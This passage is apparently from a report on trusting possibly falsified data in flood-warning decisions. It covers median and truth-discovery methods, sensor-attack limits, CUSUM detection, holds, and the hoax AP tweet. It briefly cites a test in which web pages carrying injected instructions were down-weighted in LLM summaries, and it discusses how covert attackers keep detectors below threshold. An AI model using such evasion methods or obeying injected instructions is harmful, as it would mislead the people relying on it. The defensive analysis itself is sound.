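The trimmed mean fails with three false readings because it removes only two from the top. If it removes the k highest readings and at most k readings are false, at least one of the k + 1 highest is honest, so no remaining reading is higher than the highest honest one. The same argument works at the bottom. The median also stays within the range of honest readings as long as most gauges are honest, but it can move within that range. If the opponent had falsified the three lowest readings instead of the three highest, the median would have been 303.

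Both methods need sources that measure the same quantity. For gauges spread along a river, the software must first convert each reading into an estimate for one place. If it uses the same faulty flow model for every conversion, the median will be wrong.

Another approach is to leave out one source at a time and check whether the rest agree. This works well when only one source is false. If two false sources are coordinated, removing either one still leaves a disagreement, so the software has to try leaving out every pair. Checking for three false gauges among twelve means trying 220 combinations, which a computer can still do quickly. But if the sources split into two equally large groups, each internally consistent, this method can't tell which group is false.

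Researchers have adapted the idea to text. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (2025) tested a leave-one-out filter on 43 questions with conflicting web pages. Pages with injected instructions received an average reliability score of 0.02, while merely deceptive pages scored between that and the truthful pages. A filter like this might therefore catch a clumsy attack on the control room's summaries but still give some weight to an invented breach report that looks ordinary.

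### Truth discovery, and how to abuse a good record

The median gives an excellent source no more influence than a poor one. Truth discovery tries to do better by estimating the facts and the reliability of each source together, as Li, Gao and colleagues (2015) describe in *A Survey on Truth Discovery*. One common version, called CRH, starts with equal weights and repeats two steps:

1. For each fact, it takes the weighted average of the reported values.
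2. For each source u, it adds up the squared distances between that source's reports and these averages, which gives D(u). The source's new weight is w(u) = ln(ΣD / D(u)), where ΣD is the total for all sources.

A source that stays close to the averages gains weight and then pulls the averages towards itself. The program stops when the numbers settle.

An opponent can exploit this by being accurate for a while. Suppose, with invented figures, that four volunteers have each reported 100 water levels. Three are honest and were typically 10 cm off, so each has D = 100 × 10² = 10,000. The fourth works for the opponent and was typically only 1 cm off, perhaps because she copied the official gauge, so her D is 100. Each honest volunteer gets a weight of ln(30,100/10,000) = 1.1, while she gets ln(30,100/100) = 5.7, which is 63 per cent of the total weight.

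On the night of the flood, the honest volunteers all report 300 cm and she reports 360 cm. A plain average would be 315 cm, but the earned weights give 338 cm. Repeating the program's two steps until the numbers settle lowers her weight somewhat, but the estimate is still 331 cm. She remains three times as influential as any honest volunteer, so another lie from her would also distort the estimate.

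With only ten past reports each and the same accuracy, the program would settle at 308 cm. A long good record is usually a reason to trust someone, but here it also gives the opponent more influence. Giving old reports less weight would limit this, but it would also discount the records of honest volunteers. Capping any one source's share of the total weight is simpler. In this example, a cap of 25 per cent would return the result to the plain average, and the median would be 300 cm.

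In *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021) used a computer to search for the most damaging false values. In one test, 38 people had rated the mood of 700 texts on a scale from −100 to 100, and the opponent controlled a tenth of the workers. The average error under CRH rose to 93.69. This is a squared distance, so the typical shift was probably about ten points.

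The researchers propose two defences. The first divides the sources into groups, computes a weighted average in each group and takes the median of those averages. The second removes sources with an unusually strong influence on the result. Both substantially reduced the errors in their tests. In an emergency, however, the second could remove the first honest witness, who may also be the source with the most influence.

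Truth discovery can fail even without an adversary. Six of Berti-Equille's 13 agents used the same weak model, and each answered 43 to 49 per cent of 160 exam questions correctly. A majority vote of all 13 got 62 per cent right. Dawid–Skene, a classical truth-discovery method, got 50 per cent, because it treated the six agents' agreement as evidence of reliability and ranked them above more accurate agents. The same method beat the majority vote on simulated agents with independent errors, so the failure came from the shared model. An operator who buys six summarising tools based on one language model could cause the same failure by accident.

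### How many false sources are too many

Researchers call a sensor that an opponent controls "Byzantine". *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) notes that such a sensor usually can't see the other sensors' reports. Someone who has broken into the control room's gateway can see all twelve gauges, so defences that rely on this limit wouldn't work there.

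The median needs an honest majority, which is a special case of a more general condition. A system is observable if its sensor readings over time are enough to work out its state, such as the water level along the whole river. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, proved that a program can always recover the state despite s falsified sensors if and only if the system stays observable after any 2s sensors are removed.

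The number is 2s because two explanations may fit the same readings: either the state is x and a certain s sensors are false, or the state is x′ and a different s sensors are false. Only the remaining sensors are accurate under both explanations, so only their readings can distinguish x from x′. If both states would produce the same readings on all of those sensors, nobody can tell which state is true.

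Recovery is therefore impossible once half the sensors are false, but it can fail with far fewer. Two of the control room's twelve gauges monitor the stretch by the old mill. If none of the other ten responds to what happens there, removing those two makes the stretch unobservable, so the system can't correct even one false gauge (2s = 2). When one reads 300 cm and the other 360, the officer knows that at least one is wrong but not which, even if the other ten are all correct. The town needs three gauges by the mill to tolerate one false gauge there, and five to tolerate two.

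The proof assumes a linear system with a known model, no noise in the uncorrupted sensors, and an opponent who corrupts only one fixed set of sensors. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) restates the condition with the same no-noise assumption. Real gauges are noisy, so even a system that meets the condition recovers the level only approximately.

The limit is stricter when several parties have to agree by sending each other messages. For example, three control rooms along the river might have to either all open their floodgates or all keep them shut. If the first sends "open" to the other two but the third tells the second that the order was "keep shut", the second can't know which of them is lying, because it would receive the same messages if the first had sent contradictory orders. Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved in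 1980 that without signatures, n parties can reliably agree despite f liars only if n > 3f. Agreement therefore requires at least four control rooms if one is lying and seven if two are.

With signatures, the third room would have to show the second an order to keep the gates shut, signed by the first. If the first had signed both conflicting orders, the second could see that the first was lying. This still assumes that messages arrive within a known time, which is doubtful while someone is jamming the network.

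### Writing down how much to trust a source

The methods so far give each source a weight or a vote. Analysts also need to record why they doubt a source, and the oldest method in common use is the Admiralty system, which began in the British navy. It rates the source from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), or F if nobody can judge. It rates the content separately from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable), or 6 if nobody can judge. A first-time caller who reports a breach gets an F rather than an E because the control room has no evidence that she is unreliable.

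Grading the source and the claim separately prevents a respected source from making an unlikely claim seem credible without anyone noticing. An F6 at the top of the chatbot's finding about the Chinese ship might have slowed the commanders down. However, the system has no rule for combining reports. An opponent can also improve a claim's credibility grade by planting a second report that appears to confirm it, unless the analyst checks that the confirmation is independent.

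Subjective logic expresses similar distinctions in numbers. An opinion consists of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to one, plus a base rate a that applies when there is no evidence. With r observations in favour of a claim and s against,

b = r / (r + s + 2), d = s / (r + s + 2), u = 2 / (r + s + 2),

and the resulting probability is b + a·u. Take the claim that a volunteer's next report will be correct, with a base rate of 0.5. If 50 of her past 100 reports were correct and 50 wrong, the probability is 0.5 and the uncertainty 0.02. For a complete stranger the probability is also 0.5, but the uncertainty is 1. An ordinary probability would hide this difference, although only the stranger is worth a phone call to find out more.

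The method can also discount a source's claim according to how much the source is trusted. If the officer trusts a volunteer to degree 0.5 and he holds a belief of 0.8 that the embankment has broken, the officer's belief based on his report is 0.4 and the rest becomes uncertainty. But the standard way to combine two opinions treats their evidence as independent and adds it up, so it counts copies twice. The method would also give the volunteer who reported 100 levels accurately an excellent score until she first lied.

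Dempster–Shafer theory lets a source assign part of its belief, called mass, to a set of possibilities without choosing among them. Someone who can only tell that the water near the mill comes from a drain or a breach can assign 0.7 to "drain or breach" and 0.3 to "anything". To combine two sources, Dempster's rule multiplies their masses m₁ and m₂, discards the contradictory combinations and scales up the remainder:

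m(A) = Σ m₁(B) m₂(C) / (1 − K), summed over all B and C whose overlap is exactly A.

K is the total mass of the contradictory combinations.

The mathematician Lotfi Zadeh used an example about two doctors to show how badly this can go. The example also works for a flood. One engineer is 99 per cent sure that the water comes from a blocked drain and gives 1 per cent to a failed pump. A second is 99 per cent sure of a breach and also gives 1 per cent to the pump. The pump is the only cause that both consider possible, and the product of their probabilities for it is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. K is 0.9999, and after scaling, the rule gives the pump a probability of 100 per cent, although both engineers thought it very unlikely.

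The zeros cause much of the problem, since multiplying ordinary probabilities in the same way would give the same answer. If the software first moves 10 per cent of each engineer's mass to "any of the three", the combined result is 47 per cent for the drain, 47 for the breach, 1 for the pump and 5 undecided. The officer can use that, especially if the display also shows that K was 0.81 and the experts therefore disagree sharply. The zeros are also a security problem because, under Dempster's rule, one false source that gives no mass at all to a breach rules it out, however many honest people report one. The software should therefore never let a source rule anything out completely.

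### When the outvoted source is right

The main objection to robust fusion is that it may reject the only correct source. Methods that protect against a lying minority assume that most sources are honest and make independent errors. If a common cause misleads the majority, these methods remove the evidence that the majority is wrong.

This happened without an adversary on a flight from Bilbao to Munich on 5 November 2014. The Airbus A321, with 109 people on board, had three sensors measuring the angle at which air meets the wing. Two of them froze during the climb and kept sending nearly the same value. Shortly before the aircraft reached 31,000 feet, the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot, and the flight computers, relying on the false values, pushed the nose down to prevent a stall. According to an interim report by Germany's air accident investigators, BFU (2015), the aircraft was soon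 descending at about 4,000 feet a minute, until the captain pulled his stick fully back and levelled off at 27,000 feet.

Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014* explains that the computer disregarded the working third sensor because its programming treated two similar values as correct. According to the BFU, however, the computer rejected the third sensor about a minute after the dive began, and had used only the first two in its calculations before then. The rejection therefore didn't start the dive, but the design gave the third sensor no way to stop it.

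People on the ground first suspected the wrong sensor as well. Airline technicians suggested turning off the third unit, which changed nothing. After looking at the raw values, they wrote that the other two might have frozen. The crew turned off one of those, and for the first time in almost an hour the captain no longer had to hold the stick back. His pull on the stick had saved the aircraft long before anyone found the cause. Aviation authorities later required changes, including new flight-computer software under a rule on the US Department of Transportation's website.

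Six years earlier, two such sensors had frozen on an A320 that crashed near Perpignan, killing all seven people on board. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that water had entered both sensors during the same rinse three days before the crash.

Berti-Equille's experiments show how hard it is to know when to trust a majority. Discounting the largest group of similar agents helped when that group was less accurate than the others. When it was the most accurate, discounting lowered the score in 84 per cent of randomly chosen combinations, typically by three percentage points. Neither of the two statistics she tried could distinguish these two cases without known answers. Picking the agent that did best on just 20 checked questions gave 80.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 71 per cent for discounting. All her agents were fairly small models answering exam questions, so the percentages won't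 carry over to a flood. But the control room could do something similar by checking a few gauges by hand each month, at random, and recording the results. The visits need to be a surprise because an opponent can behave well during announced ones.

One way to handle rejected sources is to keep them on the display in a minority report, with the reason for each rejection. For example, a residual test might reject the level at the mill gauge when a breach would explain it. The software can also rerun the forecast with the rejected source trusted and the sources that contradict it left out. The officer needs to know if this changes the recommendation from amber to red, but she can ignore the dispute tonight if the recommendation stays the same. An opponent could try to produce minority reports in bulk, so the display should show only those that would change the recommendation and group copies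 together.

Another remedy is to decide beforehand that no number of unprotected sources can outvote a protected one without a person's approval. The town could give one gauge by the mill its own key, power supply and cable, and a different measuring principle from the others, so that neither a stolen gateway login nor a fault in one make of gauge affects it. Attackers would then have the most reason to target this gauge, and it could still break, so the software should ask a person when other sources disagree with it instead of relying on it automatically.

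The third is a human observer who doesn't depend on the shared data supply. In *Anchoring Intelligence*, Krohley (2025) argues that the US military should use such observers. He criticizes it for treating soldiers in the field as sensors that collect data points for others to interpret. He wants them trained to write structured analyses of what they see, in a consistent format and as a regular duty, with academics working alongside them. These analyses would feed the military's AI systems and give decision-makers something to check the systems' output against.

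Krohley founded a consultancy and specialises in intelligence analysis, so he may benefit if armed forces take his advice, and the essay contains no data on whether such reports improve decisions. His claim that human observation is the only reliable way to cut through synthetic content goes too far, since double agents were among the best channels for deception in the Second World War. Also, once the reports go into the same AI system as everything else, a model may blend them with the false material they were supposed to expose. A commander who wants to use them as a check needs to see the originals separately.

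A consistent format would still help the control room, and it could be as short as four questions: What do you see? Where are you standing? When did it start? Did you see it yourself? A caller can answer them in under a minute. If someone answers the last one with "No, my neighbour posted it", the call-taker can leave that report out of the count and ask for the neighbour's number.

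## Deciding before the deadline when the data may be false

Ringing the neighbour may take five more minutes, and the officer has to decide by 02:30 even if nobody answers. To plan that time, she needs to know how quickly the software would detect false data and how much harm the delay for a check would cause if the warning is true.

### A running sum of evidence

To catch slow drift, which gets past tests of single readings, a program can use CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), which adds up the evidence from successive readings. After reading number n, the program computes

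Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + ℓₙ),

where ℓₙ is the natural logarithm of how much more probable the reading is if the data has changed than if it hasn't. The program raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h. Normal readings lower the sum, but never below zero, so a quiet month doesn't build up a reserve that later evidence would first have to use up.

If the program is set to detect a shift of δ standard deviations and the errors are normally distributed, then ℓ = δ(z − δ/2), where z is the residual in standard deviations. For δ = 2, a residual of zero subtracts 2 from the sum S and a residual of 2 adds 2, so five residuals of 2 in a row raise S from 0 to 10.

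*Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives a lower limit for the average time to a false alarm, which is eʰ readings. For one false alarm per 10,000 readings on average, h = ln 10,000, or about 9.2, is therefore high enough. After a real shift, the sum grows by an average of I = δ²/2 per reading, known as the information per reading, so the average delay is roughly

9.2 / I readings.

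No other test with the same time between false alarms has a shorter average delay in detecting a change in the worst case, according to *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022).

The table applies this formula to a gauge with a typical error of 10 cm. The second column assumes the river is rising 15 cm an hour and the forecast relies on this gauge alone.

| Shift in the readings | Forecast flood time moves by | Average delay with a reading every 10 seconds | Average delay with a reading every 5 minutes |
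|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations (20 cm) | 80 minutes | 46 seconds | 23 minutes |
| 1 standard deviation (10 cm) | 40 minutes | 3 minutes | 1.5 hours |
| Half a standard deviation (5 cm) | 20 minutes | 12 minutes | 6 hours |
| A tenth of a standard deviation (1 cm) | 4 minutes | 5 hours | 6 days |

The delays for small shifts are longer than necessary, because a threshold of 9.2 produces fewer false alarms than the town allowed when the program is looking for small shifts. With a threshold set for exactly one false alarm per 10,000 readings, the program would find the 5 cm shift in about 8 minutes instead of 12, and the 1 cm shift in about 1 hour 40 minutes instead of 5 hours.

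At one reading every ten seconds, a gauge takes only 28 hours to produce 10,000 readings. With one false alarm per 10,000 readings, twelve gauges would produce about ten false alarms a day, which is too many for a small control room. But the threshold grows only with the logarithm of the interval between false alarms. Reducing the rate to one per million readings, or about one every four months for each gauge, needs a threshold of 13.8 and makes detection only 50 per cent slower.

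These figures assume that the errors are independent and that the test is tuned to the size of the shift. Neither is certain on a river. Waves or a passing boat can push several readings in the same direction and cause extra false alarms. Tuning matters even more. If the test is tuned to a shift of two standard deviations and the real one is half a standard deviation, each reading changes the sum by 2 × (0.5 − 1) = −1 on average, so the evidence shrinks and the program may not raise an alarm for days. In general, the sum tends to fall whenever the real shift is less than half the size the test is tuned to. Adding a second test tuned to small shifts solves this but causes more false alarms.

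CUSUM finds any change relative to the forecasting model, so an alarm may also mean a bigger flood than the model expected.

### What a subtle attacker gains and gives up

An attacker who reduces the shift from two standard deviations to half of one has 16 times as long before the alarm, but the level is wrong by only a quarter as much, so the total error over time is four times as large. This suits an attacker whose damage accumulates, for example by making a reservoir release slightly too much water every hour. For an evacuation, the error at the moment of decision matters more. An error of 5 cm moves the forecast by 20 minutes, which would be enough to change the decision if the officer were already hesitating.

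Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, analysed an attacker who knows the false-alarm interval and uses it to choose how far to shift the readings. If the shift is small enough, the average detection delay grows in proportion to the interval rather than to its logarithm. By their formulas, a shift of 0.014 standard deviations would go undetected for about 4,600 readings if false alarms come every 10,000 readings. That is nearly 13 hours at one reading every ten seconds, but on the example gauge the attacker would have raised the reported river level by only 1.4 millimetres.

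Studies differ on whether such patience increases the total damage. Ramtin and colleagues multiply the delay before detection by the damage per reading and find that, under their assumptions, the total is greatest for attacks about this subtle. *Detection and Mitigation of Attacks on Transportation Networks* (2018) found the opposite in an example with traffic signals, where bigger changes to the signal schedule always blocked more vehicles before detection, even though the detector found them sooner. Both results can hold, because a bigger attack does more total damage only if the damage grows faster than the delay shrinks. Neither total includes a decision deadline, and an attack that needs days to do its damage is no use to an opponent who needs the officer to hesitate tonight.

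An attacker may also try to keep the sum just below the threshold. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) points out that this requires knowing the sum's current value, and that to reconstruct it, an attacker who knows only the test's settings would need every observation since the test began. The control room should therefore keep the running sums off any screen or server that outsiders can reach. An attacker can also pause the attack now and then so that the sum falls, which delays detection, according to *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (2018). But the readings are true during the pauses, so the attack has less effect.

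### Attacks timed to a short window

An attacker who knows the decision deadline only has to keep the false data from being detected until then, even if it becomes obvious later. If the invented control room's gauges, which send a reading every five minutes, all start to read 20 cm too low at 02:10, a test on one gauge would raise the alarm at 02:33 on average, three minutes after the 02:30 deadline.

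Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues (2026), in *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry*, describe several attacks on urgent computing, meaning systems that have to sense, decide and act within strict time limits. In one, which they call time-based data poisoning, an attacker inserts false data during a narrow window to influence an immediate decision. Despite the name, this affects the live data and not what a model has learned. In their example, false reports of congestion during an evacuation send vehicles towards blocked or unsafe roads. An attacker can also spoof sensors at the height of an emergency, when staff have few means of checking them, or delay selected messages just long enough for the system to miss its deadline. The delays may not set off an alarm, because every service still appears to be running.

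Chigullapally and colleagues explain why urgent systems are vulnerable to adversarial data. Designers often leave out checks to save time and run compressed models close to the sensors. These models answer quickly but may be confident and wrong. The paper is a survey with illustrative examples and does not measure how often such attacks succeed. *Baiting AI* (2026) simulates an industrial plant in which the attacking program learns to wait and interfere only at operationally sensitive moments. This shows that the timing can be automated in a simulation, but not that it would work in a real plant or during a real flood.

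The simplest defence is to take readings more often. If the gauges took a reading every 30 seconds whenever the forecast turned amber, the average delay in detecting a 20 cm shift would fall from 23 minutes to just over two. The batteries would drain faster, and errors in readings 30 seconds apart are less likely to be independent. The officer could also write down a provisional decision at 02:15 and have someone check any later item that would reverse it. A late item could still be true, since a real embankment can break at 02:20.

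Faster detection helps only if people can use the time it saves. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) tested language models on a computer attack whose main part lasted 60 seconds. The slowest model needed just under two minutes to analyse each five-minute stretch of data. But in a coordinated response, human decisions and approvals usually take most of the time, so cutting the analysis to one minute would make little difference. A town that needs the mayor's signature for an evacuation might save more time by getting it in advance for defined conditions.

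### Act, wait or check

Suppose, with invented figures, that a flood warning has a 30 per cent chance of being true. A needless evacuation is a loss of 10 and a missed flood is a loss of 100, in whatever unit the town uses to compare money, injuries and lost trust. A timely evacuation before a real flood is the baseline and counts as zero. Checking the warning first, with a check that is always right, delays the evacuation if the flood is real. If that delay is a loss of 15 or 30, the average losses are as follows.

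| Choice | Cost if the flood is real (30%) | Cost if it isn't (70%) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuate at once | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| Ignore the warning | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| Check first, delay costs 15 | 15 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Check first, delay costs 30 | 30 | 0 | 9 |
| Wait without checking, then evacuate anyway, delay costs 15 | 15 | 10 | 11.5 |

Checking is best if the delay costs 15, but acting at once is better if it costs 30. To find the point where the two are equal, call the probability of a flood p, the cost of a needless evacuation C and the cost of the delay D. Checking is better if

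pD < (1 − p)C, or D < (1 − p)C / p.

Here the break-even loss is 0.7 × 10 / 0.3 = 23.3. It falls as the warning becomes more credible, to 10 at a probability of 50 per cent and 4.3 at 70 per cent. An opponent who wants a needless evacuation therefore benefits from making the false warning credible, since the officer then has less reason to spend time checking it.

Waiting is the worst choice in the table apart from ignoring the warning, because it uses up time without providing any information. It can still be right if the next gauge reading will settle the question, but then it is a form of checking.

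In practice, the check can also be wrong. If it is wrong one time in ten, for both real and false warnings, and the delay causes a loss of 15, the average loss rises from 4.5 to 7.75, and evacuating at once becomes the better choice. Most of the increase comes from real floods that the check misses. If it is wrong one time in twenty, the average loss is 6.1, and checking is still better. An opponent who can falsify both the warning and the check makes the check much less reliable than past experience would suggest, so a second reading through the same gateway is a poor check.

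The officer can also use the calculation to decide what to check first. Evacuating has a lower expected loss than ignoring the warning whenever p is above 10/110, or about 9 per cent. In the earlier example of four posts about a breach, the probability was 86 per cent if the posts were independent and 4.8 per cent if three were copies. These values fall on opposite sides of the 9 per cent threshold, so her first phone call should be to find out whether three of the posts are copies.

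The same delay can do more harm closer to the deadline. A three-minute call to the lock-keeper at 02:06 does almost no harm, since the officer can still order the evacuation before 02:30. At 02:29, the same call might leave the last cars on the road when the water arrives. But the 02:30 deadline is based on a forecast that the river will overflow the embankment at 04:00. If the embankment has already broken by the mill, the deadline for the streets behind it has passed. A false report of a breach can therefore make it seem that there is no time for any check, so the officer should decide about those few streets separately from the rest of the quarter.

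### False alarms against a known threshold

Suppose the 30 per cent comes from the town's records, which contain ten similar warnings, three of them true. If an opponent causes 24 false warnings, the share of true ones falls to 3 in 34, or 8.8 per cent, just below the 9 per cent line. An officer who compared only acting with ignoring would then ignore a warning she would have acted on before. By then the town could have paid for 24 needless evacuations. In practice, many residents would have stopped leaving long before the twenty-fourth. Chigullapally and colleagues also warn that needless evacuations erode trust over time, though again without data.

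Checking makes such a campaign much less effective. Even when the probability of a flood is 8.8 per cent, a perfect check whose delay causes a loss of 15 in a real flood has an average loss of 1.3, compared with 8.8 for ignoring the warning and 9.1 for evacuating. Refuting a false warning by phone takes a few minutes of staff time. The opponent can then try to use up staff time by sending more reports to check, but that takes many more false reports than provoking an evacuation would.

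A fixed, known threshold makes the campaign easier to run. If the software alerts the officer whenever five accounts report a breach, an opponent with five accounts can alert her every night, and reports from only four accounts go unexamined. One remedy is to check some reports below the threshold at random. If staff check one in five, an opponent who makes ten attempts has an 89 per cent chance of having at least one examined. For an opponent who makes a single attempt, on the night of the flood, the chance is only 20 per cent.

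The software can also vary the threshold. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) proposes this against attackers who stay just below a detector's limit. If the CUSUM threshold of 9.2 instead alternates at random between 8.2 and 10.2, with long periods at each, the average delay hardly changes, but false alarms become about 54 per cent more frequent. This is because lowering the threshold adds more false alarms than raising it removes.

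A threshold that depends on context does less harm. Five reports of a breach in a dry August need more support than one report after three days of rain, when the gauges also show a high river. An opponent may wait for a forecast storm, but there are only a few such storms a year, so causing 24 convincing false alarms would take years.

### Reversible steps, holds and fallback modes

Before deciding whether to evacuate 4,000 people, the officer can have wardens wake residents in the streets behind the mill, bring in buses, open a shelter and stop traffic into the quarter. She can cancel all of it if the warning proves false. Suppose these preparations carry a loss of 1 but reduce the loss caused by a delayed evacuation from 30 to 15. Preparing and then checking has an average loss of 1 + 4.5 = 5.5, compared with 7 for evacuating at once and 9 for checking without preparing.

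For an action that nobody can undo, the same comparison demands stronger proof. Acting is better than not acting only if p exceeds

(cost of acting wrongly) / (cost of acting wrongly + cost of wrongly not acting).

If the harm from a mistaken missile strike is rated at 1,000 and the harm from a missed target at 100, the probability that the target is real has to be above 91 per cent to justify a strike. An opponent can produce a high probability estimate by planting false sources that agree with each other, so the rule should also require a particular kind of proof, such as two independent sources, at least one of which the opponent can't easily reach. In the Chinese ship case, the aircraft could still turn back, and the strongest proof should have been required before anyone boarded.

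Software can enforce such a rule with an automatic hold, which stops an action until a person releases it or a set time runs out. Sensible triggers include a CUSUM alarm, a failed signature check, or a recommendation that depends on a single source. Designers have to decide in advance what happens if nobody responds. For the evacuation, a missed flood is ten times as harmful as a needless evacuation, so an unanswered hold should normally end in evacuation if the probability of a flood is above 9 per cent. If nobody responds to a hold on a missile strike, the strike should not go ahead.

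Holds can also apply in only one direction. If the forecast suddenly drops from red to green at 02:20, the software could keep the red recommendation until someone confirms the change. An attacker would then need more than a stolen gateway login to cause a false all-clear.

If the data stays doubtful, the control room needs a fallback mode. It could consist of the lock-keeper's telephone number, one gauge with its own cable, the painted marks on the bridge and a printed table that gives an action for each water level. A fallback that reads the same gauges through the same gateway would fail with the main system. The fallback is less precise than the forecast, so the table should recommend evacuation at a somewhat lower level. The town also has to decide in advance who may switch to the fallback and what would justify switching back.

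### The false report from the Associated Press

Stock exchanges have used automatic holds for decades. In the United States, before 3:25 p.m., trading halts across the market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls by 7 per cent in a day, and again if the fall reaches 13 per cent. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. A separate rule pauses trading in a single share for five minutes if its price reaches the edge of a set band and stays there for 15 seconds.

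On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press, an American news agency, and falsely reported that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The message went out at 1:07:50 p.m. (Fortune, 2013). Eric Hunsader, who ran the market research firm Nanex, told Fortune that the first high-speed trading firms reacted 15 seconds later, and that a fifth of the market's trading volume then disappeared within 20 seconds. The agency announced at 1:12 that the message was false (Associated Press, 2013). The Dow Jones index had fallen by more than 150 points but soon recovered. KQED cites a Reuters estimate that the fall briefly removed $136.5 billion from the value of the S&P 500.

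Programs that trade on news normally react within milliseconds, so Hunsader thought people had made the first trades and programs had then joined in. This is one analyst's inference, but it fits the 15-second gap. The programs could spread the message's effect without reading it, because they also used other traders' selling as an input.

The fall after the hoax AP tweet was about 0.9 per cent, DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* reports, which was too small to trigger a market-wide halt. A notice from the SEC, the US market regulator, gives the lowest threshold as 10 per cent under the old rules and 7 per cent under the new rules planned for that year. The next day, SEC commissioner Daniel Gallagher wanted to know which circuit breakers, if any, had been triggered, according to Daily Maverick (2013). Exchanges had designed market-wide halts for severe falls, whatever the cause, so the halts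 offered no protection against a lie that caused a smaller fall.

Checking a second channel would have worked better. DW notes that the false message never appeared on the agency's own news wire, which media worldwide use as a source. A trading program that required a matching report there would have had no reason to sell. But a trader who waits for confirmation loses money whenever the news is true and others sell first. In the table's terms, each trader's cost of delay was above the break-even point, even though the market as a whole would have done better to wait four minutes.

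The second channel also has to be independent. In April 2025 an anonymous account on X reported that a White House adviser had said President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs. Fortune (2025) reports that the S&P 500 jumped by more than 7 per cent and then gave up nearly all the gain. According to PolitiFact, the television network CNBC repeated the claim in an on-screen graphic, and Reuters then published a story based on CNBC. A program that waited for reports from two established news organisations would have received two that both came from one post. CNBC corrected the claim within about 20 minutes. Nobody has shown that the original post was deliberately false. The market-wide halt couldn't have helped either, since it applies only to falls.

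A post from an official account isn't proof by itself either. In January 2024, hackers used the SEC's X account to announce falsely that the agency had approved a new kind of bitcoin fund. The price of bitcoin immediately rose by more than $1,000, according to the Justice Department's *Alabama Man Arrested for Role in Securities and Exchange Commission X Account*.

### Whether a hold gives the opponent what it wants

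A serious objection to holds is that an opponent who wants delay can try to trigger one on purpose, and research on trading halts gives this some support. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) built a model in which prices swing more violently as the market nears a known halt level, which makes the halt more likely. They found support for this "magnet effect" in market data. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* reports that halts on 4 and 7 January 2016 failed to calm the market and delayed price adjustment. MIT Sloan quotes Chen asking whether frequent pauses were necessary during a major fundamental shock.

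The comparison is limited because traders rush to sell before a halt for fear of being locked in, and a duty officer has no such motive. Residents might have one if they knew that the police would close the road at a certain water level. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* suggests that tying halts to how strongly prices fluctuate, instead of to a fixed price, would weaken the effect. This is another argument for thresholds that depend on context.

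By the earlier calculation, the objection is right if staff merely wait for the hold to end and then evacuate. With a delay loss of 15, their average loss is 11.5, compared with 7 for evacuating at once. If they use the hold for a perfect check, the average loss falls to 4.5, even if the opponent triggers a hold every time, provided that the warnings are still 30 per cent likely to be true. So every hold should start a specific check by a named person. An opponent may also save its interference for nights when a flood is almost certain, and on those nights any harmful delay is a mistake. The software should therefore not hold an evacuation that strong, independent evidence already supports.

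The control room should limit the total length of all holds, because three separate ten-minute holds starting at 02:06 would run past the officer's 02:30 deadline. Suppose the town's rule allows 15 minutes in all. At 02:06 the software holds the order for the full 15 minutes, while wardens start waking residents in the streets behind the mill and a call-taker rings the lock-keeper. If nobody has reached him or read the marks on the bridge by 02:21, the hold ends and the officer decides with the information she has, nine minutes before the deadline.

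## Preparing operators, testing the system and recovering from an attack

When the hold ends, the duty officer still has a red recommendation on her screen. Researchers call it over-reliance if she follows the recommendation when it is wrong, and under-reliance if she rejects it when it is right. Many measures that reduce over-reliance also increase under-reliance, so designers have to count both kinds of error.

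Suppose, with invented figures, that the software is right about 90 warnings in 100. The officer follows 95 per cent of its right recommendations and 60 per cent of its wrong ones. In every 100 warnings, she therefore rejects 4.5 right recommendations and follows 6 wrong ones, which makes 10.5 wrong decisions. The town then adds a notice to the display that the forecast may contain false data. The notice makes her warier, and she now follows 85 per cent of the right recommendations and 40 per cent of the wrong ones. Her over-reliance has fallen by a third, but she makes 13.5 + 4 = 17.5 wrong decisions. The notice helps only if more than a third of the recommendations are wrong, which could happen during an attack but is unlikely on a normal night.

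### Following wrong advice

In a randomised trial in 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All of them could consult a language model's advice, but for half the doctors the team had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the others. The loss on the three affected cases was probably about twice that 12-point gap, since the advice on the other three was sound. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, so training of this kind doesn't fully protect people from faulty advice.

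Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) tested faster decisions by asking more than 500 people, mostly students and online volunteers, to tell enemies from civilians in briefly shown pictures and decide whether to fire a simulated missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, most people changed their answer, and accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50. Because the robot's advice contained no information, any change of mind in response to it was over-reliance.

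Neither experiment varied the deadline. According to the research that *Position* reviews, people under tight deadlines tend to follow the AI's suggestions, while people with more time check them. People confident in their own judgement defer less. Some studies report more trust in AI on simple tasks, while others report more on complex ones. Of 9,275 papers on attacks against AI models, the review found only nine that dealt seriously with human factors, though it searched only titles and abstracts and may have missed some.

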